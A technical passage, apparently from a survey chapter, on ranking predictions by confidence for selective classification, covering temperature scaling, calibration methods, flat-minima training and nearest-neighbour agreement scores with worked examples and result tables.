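An estimator can also fail when the predictor changes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, trained estimators on a language model that can use tools such as search, then applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning. On one set of questions, the AUROC of an estimator based on hidden states fell from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than chance. The AUROC of another estimator, which compares intermediate and final layers, fell from 0.773 to 0.559. Scores that rely less on the details of the reasoning did not get worse, and one improved from 0.627 to 0.689.

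The change in how the model reasons caused part of the drop in AUROC. Ren and colleagues selected cases in which the old and new models had the same tool results and the same final answer. Replacing the new model's reasoning with the old model's recovered between 11% and 52% of the AUROC loss that remained in those cases, depending on the estimator.

Retraining the estimator after reinforcement learning changes the model would require new labels. StaR-TTA avoids this by using stability, meaning how often the model gives the same short answer when it repeats only the last step. More stable answers were more likely to be right both before and after reinforcement learning. StaR-TTA first trains the estimator on labelled answers from the old model, then applies a small correction so that the order of its scores on unlabelled answers from the new model follows stability more closely. The average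 AUROC on four question sets was 0.721.

StaR-TTA uses both pointwise and pairwise losses. The estimator trains on the old model's answers with cross-entropy and the logistic pair loss, which compares right answers with wrong ones. Two more terms, one pointwise and one pairwise, use stability in place of the labels. The later correction relies on a pairwise loss because stability indicates which of two answers is more reliable but not how likely either is to be right. A penalty on large adjustments keeps the new scores close to the original ones, so that noisy stability estimates do not override what the estimator learned from labels.

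## Why calibration does not fix the ranking

A separate estimator of correctness needs its own training data. Recalibration is simpler because it keeps the classifier and its confidence score, and only adjusts the score's values to match how often predictions are correct. It can help separate errors from correct predictions only if it also changes the order of the scores, moving correct predictions above errors.

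### Temperature scaling

The most widely used method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The user chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled examples outside the training set. A temperature above 1 lowers every MSP, and one below 1 raises it. For example, with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0, T = 2 lowers the MSP from 0.70 to 0.52. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change.

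With two classes, the order of the MSPs can't change either. If d is the gap between the two logits, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the larger exponential gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

For any fixed T, a larger gap d makes the exponential smaller and the MSP larger, so the MSP ranks predictions by d at every temperature. AUROC, AURC and AUGRC therefore stay the same, although ECE may improve greatly.

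With more classes, the formula has one term for each class that was not predicted:

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)),

where dⱼ is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class j. The order can now depend on the temperature, as two inputs with three classes show.

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2.31 | MSP at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, −40 | 0.982 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| 12, 6.4, 6.4 | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.670 |

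The first input has one competing class at a distance of 4, and its third class is too far away to matter. The second input has two competing classes at a distance of 5.6. At T = 1, the sum is 0.018 for the first input and 2 × 0.0037 = 0.007 for the second, so the second has the higher MSP. At T = 4, the sums are 0.368 and 2 × 0.247 = 0.493, so the first has the higher MSP. A higher temperature makes near and distant classes contribute more equally to the sum, so the number of competing classes matters more.

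T = 4 corrects the order of the pair if the first prediction is correct and the second is wrong, but misorders the pair if the reverse is true. Cross-entropy does not compare the two inputs, so choosing T to minimise it does not favour the correct order.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals affect very few inputs, because two MSPs are equal only at isolated temperatures and only for finely tuned logits. But a reversal only requires the MSPs to cross somewhere between T = 1 and the chosen temperature. In the example, replacing the two 6.4s with any shared value from about 5.3 to 7.3 still reverses the order between T = 1 and T = 4. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much temperature scaling changes the ranking.

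### Mixed results for a single temperature

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured AUROC (in per cent) for three networks on each of two datasets. It compared the unscaled MSP with the MSP after temperature scaling, using either a temperature fitted on validation data or the best temperature found using the test set.

| Dataset and network | Unscaled | Fitted on validation data | Best on test data |
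|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.76 | 89.15 | 90.88 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 | 92.30 | 93.47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.05 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 85.00 | 84.66 | 85.01 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 | 87.55 | 87.77 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 | 85.82 | 86.48 |

The fitted temperature made the ranking worse in all six cases, by up to 1.8 points, so reversals are not negligible. Even choosing the temperature with the test labels, which no real user could do, improved the ranking by less than 0.25 points.

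Galil and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Temperature scaling improved both AUROC and selective prediction in most of their 523 ImageNet classifiers. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) also reports a small benefit. Across 1,115 ImageNet models, temperature scaling lowered a version of AURC adapted to class hierarchies by an average of 2.6%.

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) found a slight loss on ImageNet too, so the number of classes may not explain the disagreement, even though ImageNet's 1,000 classes give the temperature many more terms to reweight. Over ten classifiers, average AUROC fell from 85.96 to 85.41 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points on four collections of unusual images, such as sketches. The effect seems to be a by-product of fitting T to an objective other than ranking, and its direction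 depends on the network and the data. Anyone who uses temperature scaling for selective classification should compare AUROC or AUGRC before and after it on labelled examples.

The same paper shows that temperatures can help if each image gets its own. The classifier processes the original image and three altered copies: one rotated, one in grey and one with shifted colours. A very small network reads the probabilities for the copies and outputs a temperature for the original. It is trained to raise the MSP on correct predictions and lower it on errors. This raised AUROC to 87.44 on the ordinary ImageNet photographs, and from 86.59 to 90.52 on pictures from wildlife cameras. On a CIFAR-10 test set it gained only 0.07 points, because the classifiers' predictions on the copies were much less varied. The improvement comes from new evidence about whether each image's prediction survives small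 alterations, and gathering it takes four passes through the classifier instead of one.

### Calibrating during training

Other methods change the training itself to prevent overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues tested five of them:

- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.
- Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the labelled class from 1 to a slightly smaller number and divides the rest among the other classes.
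- Focal loss gives less weight to examples on which the labelled class already has a high probability.
- CS-KD trains the network to give similar outputs for different images of the same class.
- A penalty on the logits discourages large values.

They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with three runs of each, and also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The table shows the averages for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and the last column is the share of errors accepted at a 95% true positive rate.

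| Training | AUROC | AURC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.76 | 9.94 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 15.05 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 24.50 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 10.70 | 45.9% |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 18.02 | 44.0% |
| Logit penalty | 87.19 | 14.21 | 45.7% |

All five methods lowered AUROC for all four architectures on CIFAR-10, though focal loss lowered it only slightly for ResNet110. Calibration improved at the same time. For ResNet110, mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. The ImageNet results were similar.

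The last column barely changes. With either cross-entropy or label smoothing, a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions also accepts about 45% of the errors. At looser thresholds, the areas under the two ROC curves can differ by at most 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.75 points. At least 6 of the 8.9 AUROC points lost to label smoothing must therefore come from worse ordering among the more confident predictions. This loss matters a lot to users who accept only the most confident predictions, and little to those who accept nearly everything.

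The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered the AUROC of ResNet110 from 85.00 to 82.85. Mixup improved AURC for three of the four architectures on this dataset. With WideResNet, the classifier made fewer errors, so AURC fell from 51.97 to 50.54 even though AUROC also fell slightly. Mixup can therefore help a selective classifier even when it worsens the ranking.

### How calibration can remove information about difficulty

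Zhu and colleagues suggest that these methods calibrate by lowering confidence on all examples, which erases information about how hard each one is. Label smoothing shows how this could happen. With ten classes and a target of 0.95 for the labelled class, the loss on every training image is lowest when the labelled logit is ln(0.95 / (0.05/9)) = 5.14 above each of the others. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such optimum, so the gap can keep growing on an easy image while staying smaller on a hard one. Label smoothing pulls both images toward the same gap, and their order then depends on small, uninformative variations.

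As evidence, Zhu and colleagues report that, during training with these methods, the confidence of correct predictions fell on average and overlapped more with the confidence of errors. Only the overlap is directly relevant to the ranking. Reducing overconfidence does not always harm the ranking much, since focal loss more than halved the ECE of ResNet110 with almost no loss of AUROC.

The follow-up study describes the problem more formally. The average of a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy or the Brier score, splits into three parts:

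- Calibration loss arises when the stated confidence differs from the average accuracy at that confidence.
- Grouping loss arises when predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being right.
- Irreducible loss comes from outcomes that nobody could predict from the input.

Suppose a network gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.90. Half of them have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 65% chance, so average accuracy is 80%. With the Brier score, the calibration loss is (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01. The grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, because each half differs from the average by 0.15. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, which is 0.1375. Changing the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 eliminates the calibration loss but leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Reducing the grouping loss requires other information to separate the better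 half from the worse half, because all 100 predictions have the same confidence.

A score of 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every error would have perfect calibration and perfect ranking, so the two don't conflict in principle. But one can improve while the other gets worse, even within one family of networks. Galil and colleagues found that larger DLA networks had better AUROC but worse ECE than smaller ones, while in the XCiT family it was the other way round.

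Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can also rank errors badly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.13 for MSP but 85.00 for the largest logit and 84.72 for the energy score, which combines all the logits. Errors on familiar kinds of images tend to occur where two classes are nearly equally probable. The largest logit does not reflect how close the second-largest is. It is 12 for both inputs in the temperature example, and it would still be 12 if the second-largest logit were 11.9.

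### The gap to a perfect ordering

To measure how far a selective classifier is from the ideal, Rabanser and Papernot compare its accuracy at each coverage with that of a perfect ordering. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a and of a/c at any higher coverage c. The selective classification gap is the perfect ordering's accuracy minus the classifier's. Its average over all coverages equals E-AURC.

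They attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise:** some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets them wrong at times.
- **Limited capacity:** the classifier makes mistakes that a better one would avoid.
- **Ranking error:** the system accepts inputs with a lower chance of being right than others it rejects.
- **Sampling noise:** a test set of n examples gives estimates that vary by an amount proportional to 1/√n.
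- **Shift and imperfect training:** the inputs in use differ from the training data, or training stopped short of the best weights.

Ranking error is the accuracy lost on accepted inputs because the score does not order inputs by their chance of being right. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate overall and accepts 80% of its inputs, of which 94% are correct. Ranking every correct prediction above every wrong one would raise that to 100%, so the gap is 6 points. If the 80% of inputs with the highest chance of being right have an average chance of 97%, then 3 points of the gap are ranking error. The other 3 would remain even if the score ordered inputs exactly by that chance.

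The other terms are harder to separate. The printed formula for limited capacity is zero wherever a two-class classifier predicts class 1, even if that prediction is a poor choice. If the term instead counts avoidable mistakes, as the text describes, then label noise and limited capacity together equal the expected error rate among accepted predictions. The gap can't exceed that error rate, so the bound holds without the ranking term. The five terms are useful as a list of causes, but they overlap and do not add up to the gap.

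A strictly increasing rescaling of the score, such as squaring it, changes none of the five terms, because the predicted classes stay the same and the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot write that such a rescaling reduces the capacity term, but their definition of that term depends only on the predicted classes and the accepted inputs. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse because it replaces all scores within a range with a single value, which creates ties. Temperature scaling with three or more classes can improve or worsen the ranking term.

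Their results on CIFAR-100 fit this. For a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels during training and adds an output for abstaining, reduced the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. In other tests, the gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about, for smaller networks, and for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

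They also trained a small network on embeddings to predict the classifier's errors. On CIFAR-10 it hardly improved on the classifier's confidence, but on CIFAR-100 it improved on both MSP and temperature-scaled MSP. It had no such advantage over the ensembles. This gives a practical test. If an estimator trained on held-out examples beats the confidence score, the embedding contains evidence that the score does not use. The comparison used squared error, which also rewards better calibration, so anyone interested in ranking should compare AUROC as well.

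Fewer errors can shrink the gap without any improvement in the ranking, as the same paper's results for two language models show.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | E-AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

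The last column, calculated here from the other two, corrects for the number of errors. The larger model has a smaller gap on both sets of multiple-choice questions, but it orders its answers no better than the smaller one.

### Ranking can get worse while accuracy improves

When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, its test accuracy kept rising until the end of training, but its AUROC fell in the last phase. They call this reliable overfitting and also found it with other networks and datasets. Stopping early would preserve the better ranking but leave the network considerably less accurate.

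Part of such a fall may be harmless, since a network that corrects its easier errors is left with ones that are harder to detect. But higher accuracy doesn't have to cause this fall, because Zhu and colleagues found training methods that improve both accuracy and error detection.

Their methods look for flat minima. Training ends at a minimum, a set of weights where the loss is low, and the minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Suppose the loss is 10w² around one minimum and 0.05 + w² around another, where w is a single weight's distance from the bottom of the minimum. By the standard of ordinary training, the first is better because its loss reaches 0. But if the weight moves 0.1 from the bottom, the loss rises to 0.10 at the first minimum and only to 0.06 at the second, which is flatter.

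Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses this comparison directly. At each step it finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then adjusts the original weights to reduce the loss at that worst point. This roughly doubles the computation for training. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead averages the weights from different points in training. If the average of two saved values of a weight is 1.2 and the next value is 1.5, the new average is (2 × 1.2 + 1.5)/3 = 1.3. FMFP, short for "flat minima for failure prediction", combines SAM and SWA. All three methods produce a single network that needs one pass per prediction.

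Zhu and colleagues reason that a correct prediction with a large margin over the other classes is hard to overturn by changing the weights, so flat minima should coincide with large margins on correct predictions. This does not explain why errors should become less confident, since a confident error also has a large margin. Zhu and colleagues suggest that flat minima also make networks rely less on misleading features, such as a background typical of the wrong class. The theory is speculative, but the results are fairly consistent. The table shows AUROC, with CRL as the comparison because it was the strongest earlier method.

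| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | CRL | SAM | SWA | FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.76 | 92.86 | 93.73 | 93.69 | 93.76 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 | 94.24 | 95.10 | 95.31 | 95.43 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 93.64 | 94.55 | 94.31 | 94.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.02 | 93.27 | 93.92 | 94.54 | 94.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 85.00 | 86.32 | 86.38 | 86.86 | 87.24 |
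| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 | 88.77 | 88.82 | 89.23 | 89.53 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 | 87.19 | 87.01 | 87.34 | 87.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvMixer | 86.28 | 87.59 | 87.11 | 86.56 | 88.04 |

FMFP beat CRL in all eight settings, by 0.45 to 1.5 points. CRL had a higher AUROC than SAM or SWA in three comparisons, all on CIFAR-100, although the paper says that both methods consistently outperformed it. SWA alone achieved most of FMFP's gain on CIFAR-10 and adds very little computation, so it is sensible to try first.

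Accuracy also differed between the methods. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AURC was 9.94 with cross-entropy, 7.54 with CRL and 5.57 with FMFP. The E-AURC values imply error rates of about 6.3%, 6.6% and 5.7%, respectively. CRL improved the ranking despite slightly more errors, while FMFP improved both ranking and accuracy. FMFP's AURC is lower than the 6.02 that Moon and colleagues obtained with CRL after longer training, although the two ResNet110 designs are not identical.

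Calibration improved along with the ranking. In the same setting, ECE fell from 4.14% to 1.65% with CRL and to 0.50% with FMFP. But many errors still received high confidence. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, 39.5% of the FMFP network's errors on CIFAR-10 and 62.6% on CIFAR-100 were also accepted.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on test images corrupted in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. The table shows average AUROC.

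| Network | Cross-entropy | CRL | FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 79.45 | 82.54 | 84.72 |
| WideResNet | 83.81 | 85.91 | 87.34 |
| DenseNet | 81.97 | 83.51 | 84.90 |
| ConvMixer | 81.28 | 82.46 | 84.93 |

The order of the methods stayed the same, and FMFP's advantage over cross-entropy grew from 3.0 to 5.3 points for ResNet110. But every FMFP network ranked its predictions on corrupted images worse than the ordinary network of the same design did on clean images.

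All these networks were trained from scratch on small images. CRL's advantage did not carry over reliably to the pretrained video networks that Liu and colleagues tested, and the gains from flat minima would also need to be tested separately on such networks.

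## Scoring a prediction by the labels of its nearest training examples

Softmax confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is right. In *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) multiplied every pixel of a photograph by 1.3, and their network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose from 0.925 to 0.969. Mandelbaum and Weinshall proposed the neighbour agreement score in the same year. It is based on the training examples instead, and is high when those most similar to the input have the label that the network predicts.

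### The procedure

The score can be added to any trained classifier:

1. Run every training example through the network once, and store its embedding f(x) and its label.
2. For a new input x, compute the embedding and the predicted class ŷ as usual.
3. Find the k training examples whose embeddings are closest to f(x) in Euclidean distance. Call the distances d₁, …, dₖ and the labels y₁, …, yₖ.
4. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−dⱼ), so that closer neighbours count more.
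5. Divide the total weight of the neighbours labelled ŷ by the total weight of all k neighbours:

   D(x) = Σ_{j: yⱼ = ŷ} exp(−dⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ).

The score is 1 if every neighbour has the predicted label and 0 if none does. The output layer still chooses the class, and the neighbours affect only the confidence score.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall set k to the number of training examples per class, which is 500 for CIFAR-100, but k = 50 often worked just as well. Distant neighbours add little because the weights fall quickly with distance. A neighbour 5 units farther away than the nearest one has less than 1% of the nearest one's weight. Simply counting the neighbours with the predicted label performed about as well as the weighted share.

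### A worked example

Suppose the network predicts class A, and the three nearest training examples have the labels A, A and B.

| Label | Distance | Weight | Distance plus 10 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.368 | 11.0 | 0.0000167 |
| A | 1.2 | 0.301 | 11.2 | 0.0000137 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.223 | 11.5 | 0.0000101 |

With the original distances, the score is (0.368 + 0.301) / 0.892 = 0.750. Adding 10 to every distance multiplies every weight by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000. This factor cancels in the division, so the score stays at 0.750 even though the input is now roughly ten times as far from the training examples. If all three neighbours had the label A, the score would be 1 at any distance.

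The score depends on the scale of the embedding. Doubling the distances raises it to 0.82, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.994, because the nearest neighbour then has almost all the weight. Mandelbaum and Weinshall tried correcting for scale, for instance with the mean distance, but this made the results worse.

In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−110) rounds to 0, so the formula can become 0/0 when all distances are large. Subtracting the smallest distance from all of them first prevents this and leaves the score unchanged, because the common factor cancels.

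### Agreement is not familiarity

The division removes the overall density from the score and leaves only the agreement among the neighbours, although Mandelbaum and Weinshall describe the score as an estimate of the local density of training examples with the predicted label. The score therefore detects an unfamiliar input only if the input lies between classes, where the neighbours have mixed labels or mostly belong to a class other than the predicted one.

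Suppose embeddings lie on a line, with one training example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. The network predicts A for anything below 5.

- An input at 5 is equally far from both, so its score is 0.5.
- An input at 1 has distances 1 and 9, and its score is 0.9997.
- An input at −50 has distances 50 and 60, and its score is 0.99995.

Moving the last input to −5,000 would not lower its neighbour agreement score, because the score depends only on the difference between the two distances, which stays at 10. Subramanya and colleagues argue that distances are a better basis for confidence because a point at infinity is about equally far from all classes. The ratio of the two distances does approach 1, but the score does not use the ratio.

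Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an input can also lie off the line. If the input at 1 moves 100 units at a right angle to the line, its distances become about 100.0 and 100.4, and its score falls to 0.60. Whether an unfamiliar input gets a low score therefore depends on its direction from the training examples. Scores that use absolute distances or distance ratios behave differently.

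Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that a network may have low confidence either because the input is ambiguous or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Their method finds neighbours at every layer of the network and counts those whose labels differ from the prediction. On geometrically altered images and images from unknown classes, it gave a credibility below 10%, while the softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. These lower values are useful only if familiar images still receive higher ones.

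### Two ways to prepare the embedding

Cross-entropy trains the embedding for the output layer, which computes a weighted sum for each class. Two images of the same class can be far apart in the embedding as long as the right class gets the largest sum for both. Euclidean distance may therefore be a poor measure of similarity, so Mandelbaum and Weinshall changed the training in two alternative ways.

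The first adds a contrastive pair loss, which depends on whether two examples have the same label:

- same label: L(i, j) = ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖
- different labels: L(i, j) = max(0, m − ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖)

The margin m is the distance beyond which a pair of examples from different classes adds nothing to the loss. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus α times the average pair loss, with m = 25 and α = 0.2. Two cats at a distance of 3 have a pair loss of 3. A cat and a truck have a pair loss of 15 at a distance of 10, and none at 30.

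Each mini-batch contains half as many pairs as examples. With 100 classes, only about 1% of random pairs share a label, so the researchers made sure that same-class pairs made up at least 20% of each batch.

If this training carries over to new images, a clear image of a cat should land close to the training images of cats and far from those of any other class. Neighbours from mixed classes then become a stronger sign that the prediction may be wrong. Pair losses that allowed some distance between examples of the same class gave worse results, especially with many classes.

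The second way is adversarial training, which alters each training image to make it harder to classify:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each value in the image, whether increasing it would raise the classification loss. The method moves each value by ε = 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on both the original and the altered image.

Adversarial training does not use distances between embeddings, so its benefit surprised Mandelbaum and Weinshall. They suggest that it pushes apart neighbouring examples with different labels. This explanation is plausible because the network has to classify an image correctly even after a shift toward another class. However, they did not test it directly. Adversarial training needs fewer settings than the pair loss but can double the training time. Combining the two gave worse results.

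Later evidence also favours training the embedding. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) detect unfamiliar images by their absolute distance from the training set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with cross-entropy accepted 29.15% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 11.07% for one trained with a contrastive loss.

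### How well the score detected errors

Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested small convolutional networks that were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-100, 93.5% on SVHN and 70.5% on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors.

| Dataset | Training | MSP | Negative entropy | Neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.789 |
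| CIFAR-100 | Pair loss | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| STL-10 | Ordinary | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.798 |
| STL-10 | Pair loss | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.863 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| SVHN | Pair loss | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.925 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.925 |

On ordinary networks, the score was worse than entropy on two datasets and tied with it on the third. These results don't support using the score on an existing network without retraining.

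With the pair loss, the score beat entropy on all three datasets. Its lead on STL-10 and SVHN was partly due to the pair loss making entropy worse. Compared with entropy on an ordinary network, the score's gains were 0.020 on CIFAR-100, 0.018 on STL-10 and 0.009 on SVHN.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall report a significant improvement in all cases when the network is suitably trained. Their claim is convincing for STL-10, where the best AUROC was 0.863 for neighbour agreement and 0.816 for entropy. On CIFAR-100, the best AUROCs were 0.853 for neighbour agreement and 0.851 for entropy with adversarial training. With 10,000 test images and about 4,000 errors, each AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the 0.002 difference is not evidence that either score is better.

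MC dropout made the neighbour agreement score much worse. Averaging 100 passes through an ordinary network gave the score an AUROC of 0.726 on CIFAR-100 and 0.671 on STL-10, while entropy reached 0.833 and 0.810 with the same method.

### Taking the neighbours from a second network

The score improved further on two datasets when one network made the prediction and a second, trained with the pair loss, supplied the embedding. The next table shows each score's highest AUROC across the three kinds of training, always using two networks.

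| Score | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 0.857 | 0.816 | 0.920 |
| Neighbour agreement, each network's own embedding | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.926 |
| Neighbour agreement, second network's embedding | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.929 |

Even predictions from an ordinary CIFAR-100 network reached 0.876 this way. Mandelbaum and Weinshall did not investigate why, but it is probably because the two networks make different errors. When the first network is wrong, the neighbours in the second network's embedding may have a different label from the one it predicted, so the score partly measures whether the two networks agree. Comparing the score with a direct check of whether both networks predict the same class would show how much the neighbours add.

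The researchers also used the score to weight votes in larger ensembles. Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A simple average favours the second class by 0.6 to 0.4. If the first network's score is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2, the weighted sums are 0.58 for the first class and 0.52 for the second, so the ensemble predicts the first class.

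This weighted average was the most accurate way to combine the networks. Every other method tested that did not use neighbour agreement, including weighting by entropy, was less accurate than a simple average. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the best ensembles were half networks trained with the pair loss and half adversarially trained networks. The improvement on SVHN was smaller but consistent.

### Unfamiliar images

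Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested the score on unfamiliar images by training networks on STL-10 and mixing SVHN house numbers into the test set. They then repeated the experiment with the datasets swapped. In this test, AUROC is the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

| Familiar images | Training | Negative entropy | Neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Ordinary | 0.810 | 0.798 |
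| STL-10 | Pair loss | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| SVHN | Pair loss | 0.933 | 0.934 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.992 | 0.996 |

Neighbour agreement was again worse than entropy on ordinary networks. Most of the gain from adversarial training did not depend on the neighbours, since the score for entropy alone rose from 0.810 to 0.870 on STL-10 and from 0.917 to 0.992 on SVHN.

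The high values suggest that many of the unfamiliar images landed between classes. This result is specific to these images and embeddings, and house numbers are as easy to distinguish from photographs here as in the tests of CRL. The score would miss unfamiliar images whose embeddings fall among those of a known class.

### Combining neighbours with the network's output

Neighbours and softmax probabilities can each provide information that the other lacks. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) find an input's nearest neighbours in each class separately and compute exp(−d) for each neighbour, where d is its distance from the input. A small network, trained on validation data, combines these values with the softmax probabilities. The method does not divide the exp(−d) values by their sum, so absolute distance can affect the result.

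On seven tabular datasets, the combination detected errors better than either source alone. On images, the benefit varied. AUROC rose from 83.72% with MSP to 87.52% with the combination on CIFAR-10, but only from 91.31% to 91.52% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tested separately what the neighbours' labels add to their distances. They multiply all logits by

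W = (α/k) Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ) + λ(S/k + b),

where S is the number of neighbours with the predicted label, and validation data determine α, τ, λ and b. A small W lowers the confidence, just as a high temperature does. With α = λ = 0.5, τ = 1 and b = 0.1, the three neighbours in the worked example give W = 0.149 + 0.383 = 0.53. Adding 10 to the distances reduces W to 0.38, whereas the neighbour agreement score would stay the same.

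The table compares E-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on three language tasks: judging whether a review is positive, judging how two sentences relate logically, and marking names of people, places and organisations.

| Task | MSP | Distances only | Distances and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.60 | 9.36 | 7.97 |
| Sentence pairs | 31.29 | 30.22 | 23.83 |
| Names in broadcast news | 21.90 | 17.63 | 20.14 |

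The labels helped on the first two tasks mainly by lowering confidence in errors. When Hashimoto and colleagues applied the film-review network to restaurant reviews, adding the labels reduced the average W for errors from 0.41 to 0.27 but left it almost unchanged for correct predictions. On names, the labels made the ranking worse. The researchers suspect that the large number of classes or their unequal sizes caused this.

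Neighbours may improve confidence scores less for recent image networks. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing scores on ImageNet networks, using corrupted and unusual images. The best scores based only on embeddings had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.03 lower than MSP. The comparison did not include the neighbour agreement score, but it included several related scores that use neighbours or distances.

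Shin and Kim also found that measuring an input's distance to its predicted class, instead of to the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP. They conclude that MSP already contains most of the information about how well the classes separate. The same may be true of neighbour agreement, which also measures class separation. Tests of neighbour agreement should therefore compare MSP with both neighbour agreement alone and the two combined.

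### The cost of storing and searching the training set

The score requires the training embeddings at prediction time. One million embeddings of 1,000 numbers each take 4 GB at four bytes per number. A direct search computes a million distances per input, which takes about a billion multiplications.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall used established methods to thin a training set to 5% of its examples without affecting performance. They estimate that searching a million images would take at most 5 million operations with both thinning and an approximate search that is ten times faster than an exact one. Thinning alone would leave about 50 million operations.

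Faster exact methods exist for vectors with few dimensions. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, explain that these methods give no speed-up in high dimensions. Faiss, a widely used program for neighbour search, therefore offers approximate methods. One of them divides the N stored vectors into K groups and searches only the P groups whose centres are closest to the input. If the groups are equally large, this takes

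K + P × N/K

distance computations. With a million vectors, 3,000 groups and 10 groups searched, that is about 6,300 instead of a million. The search misses any neighbour in the other groups. Faiss can also compress the vectors, which saves memory but makes the distances less accurate.

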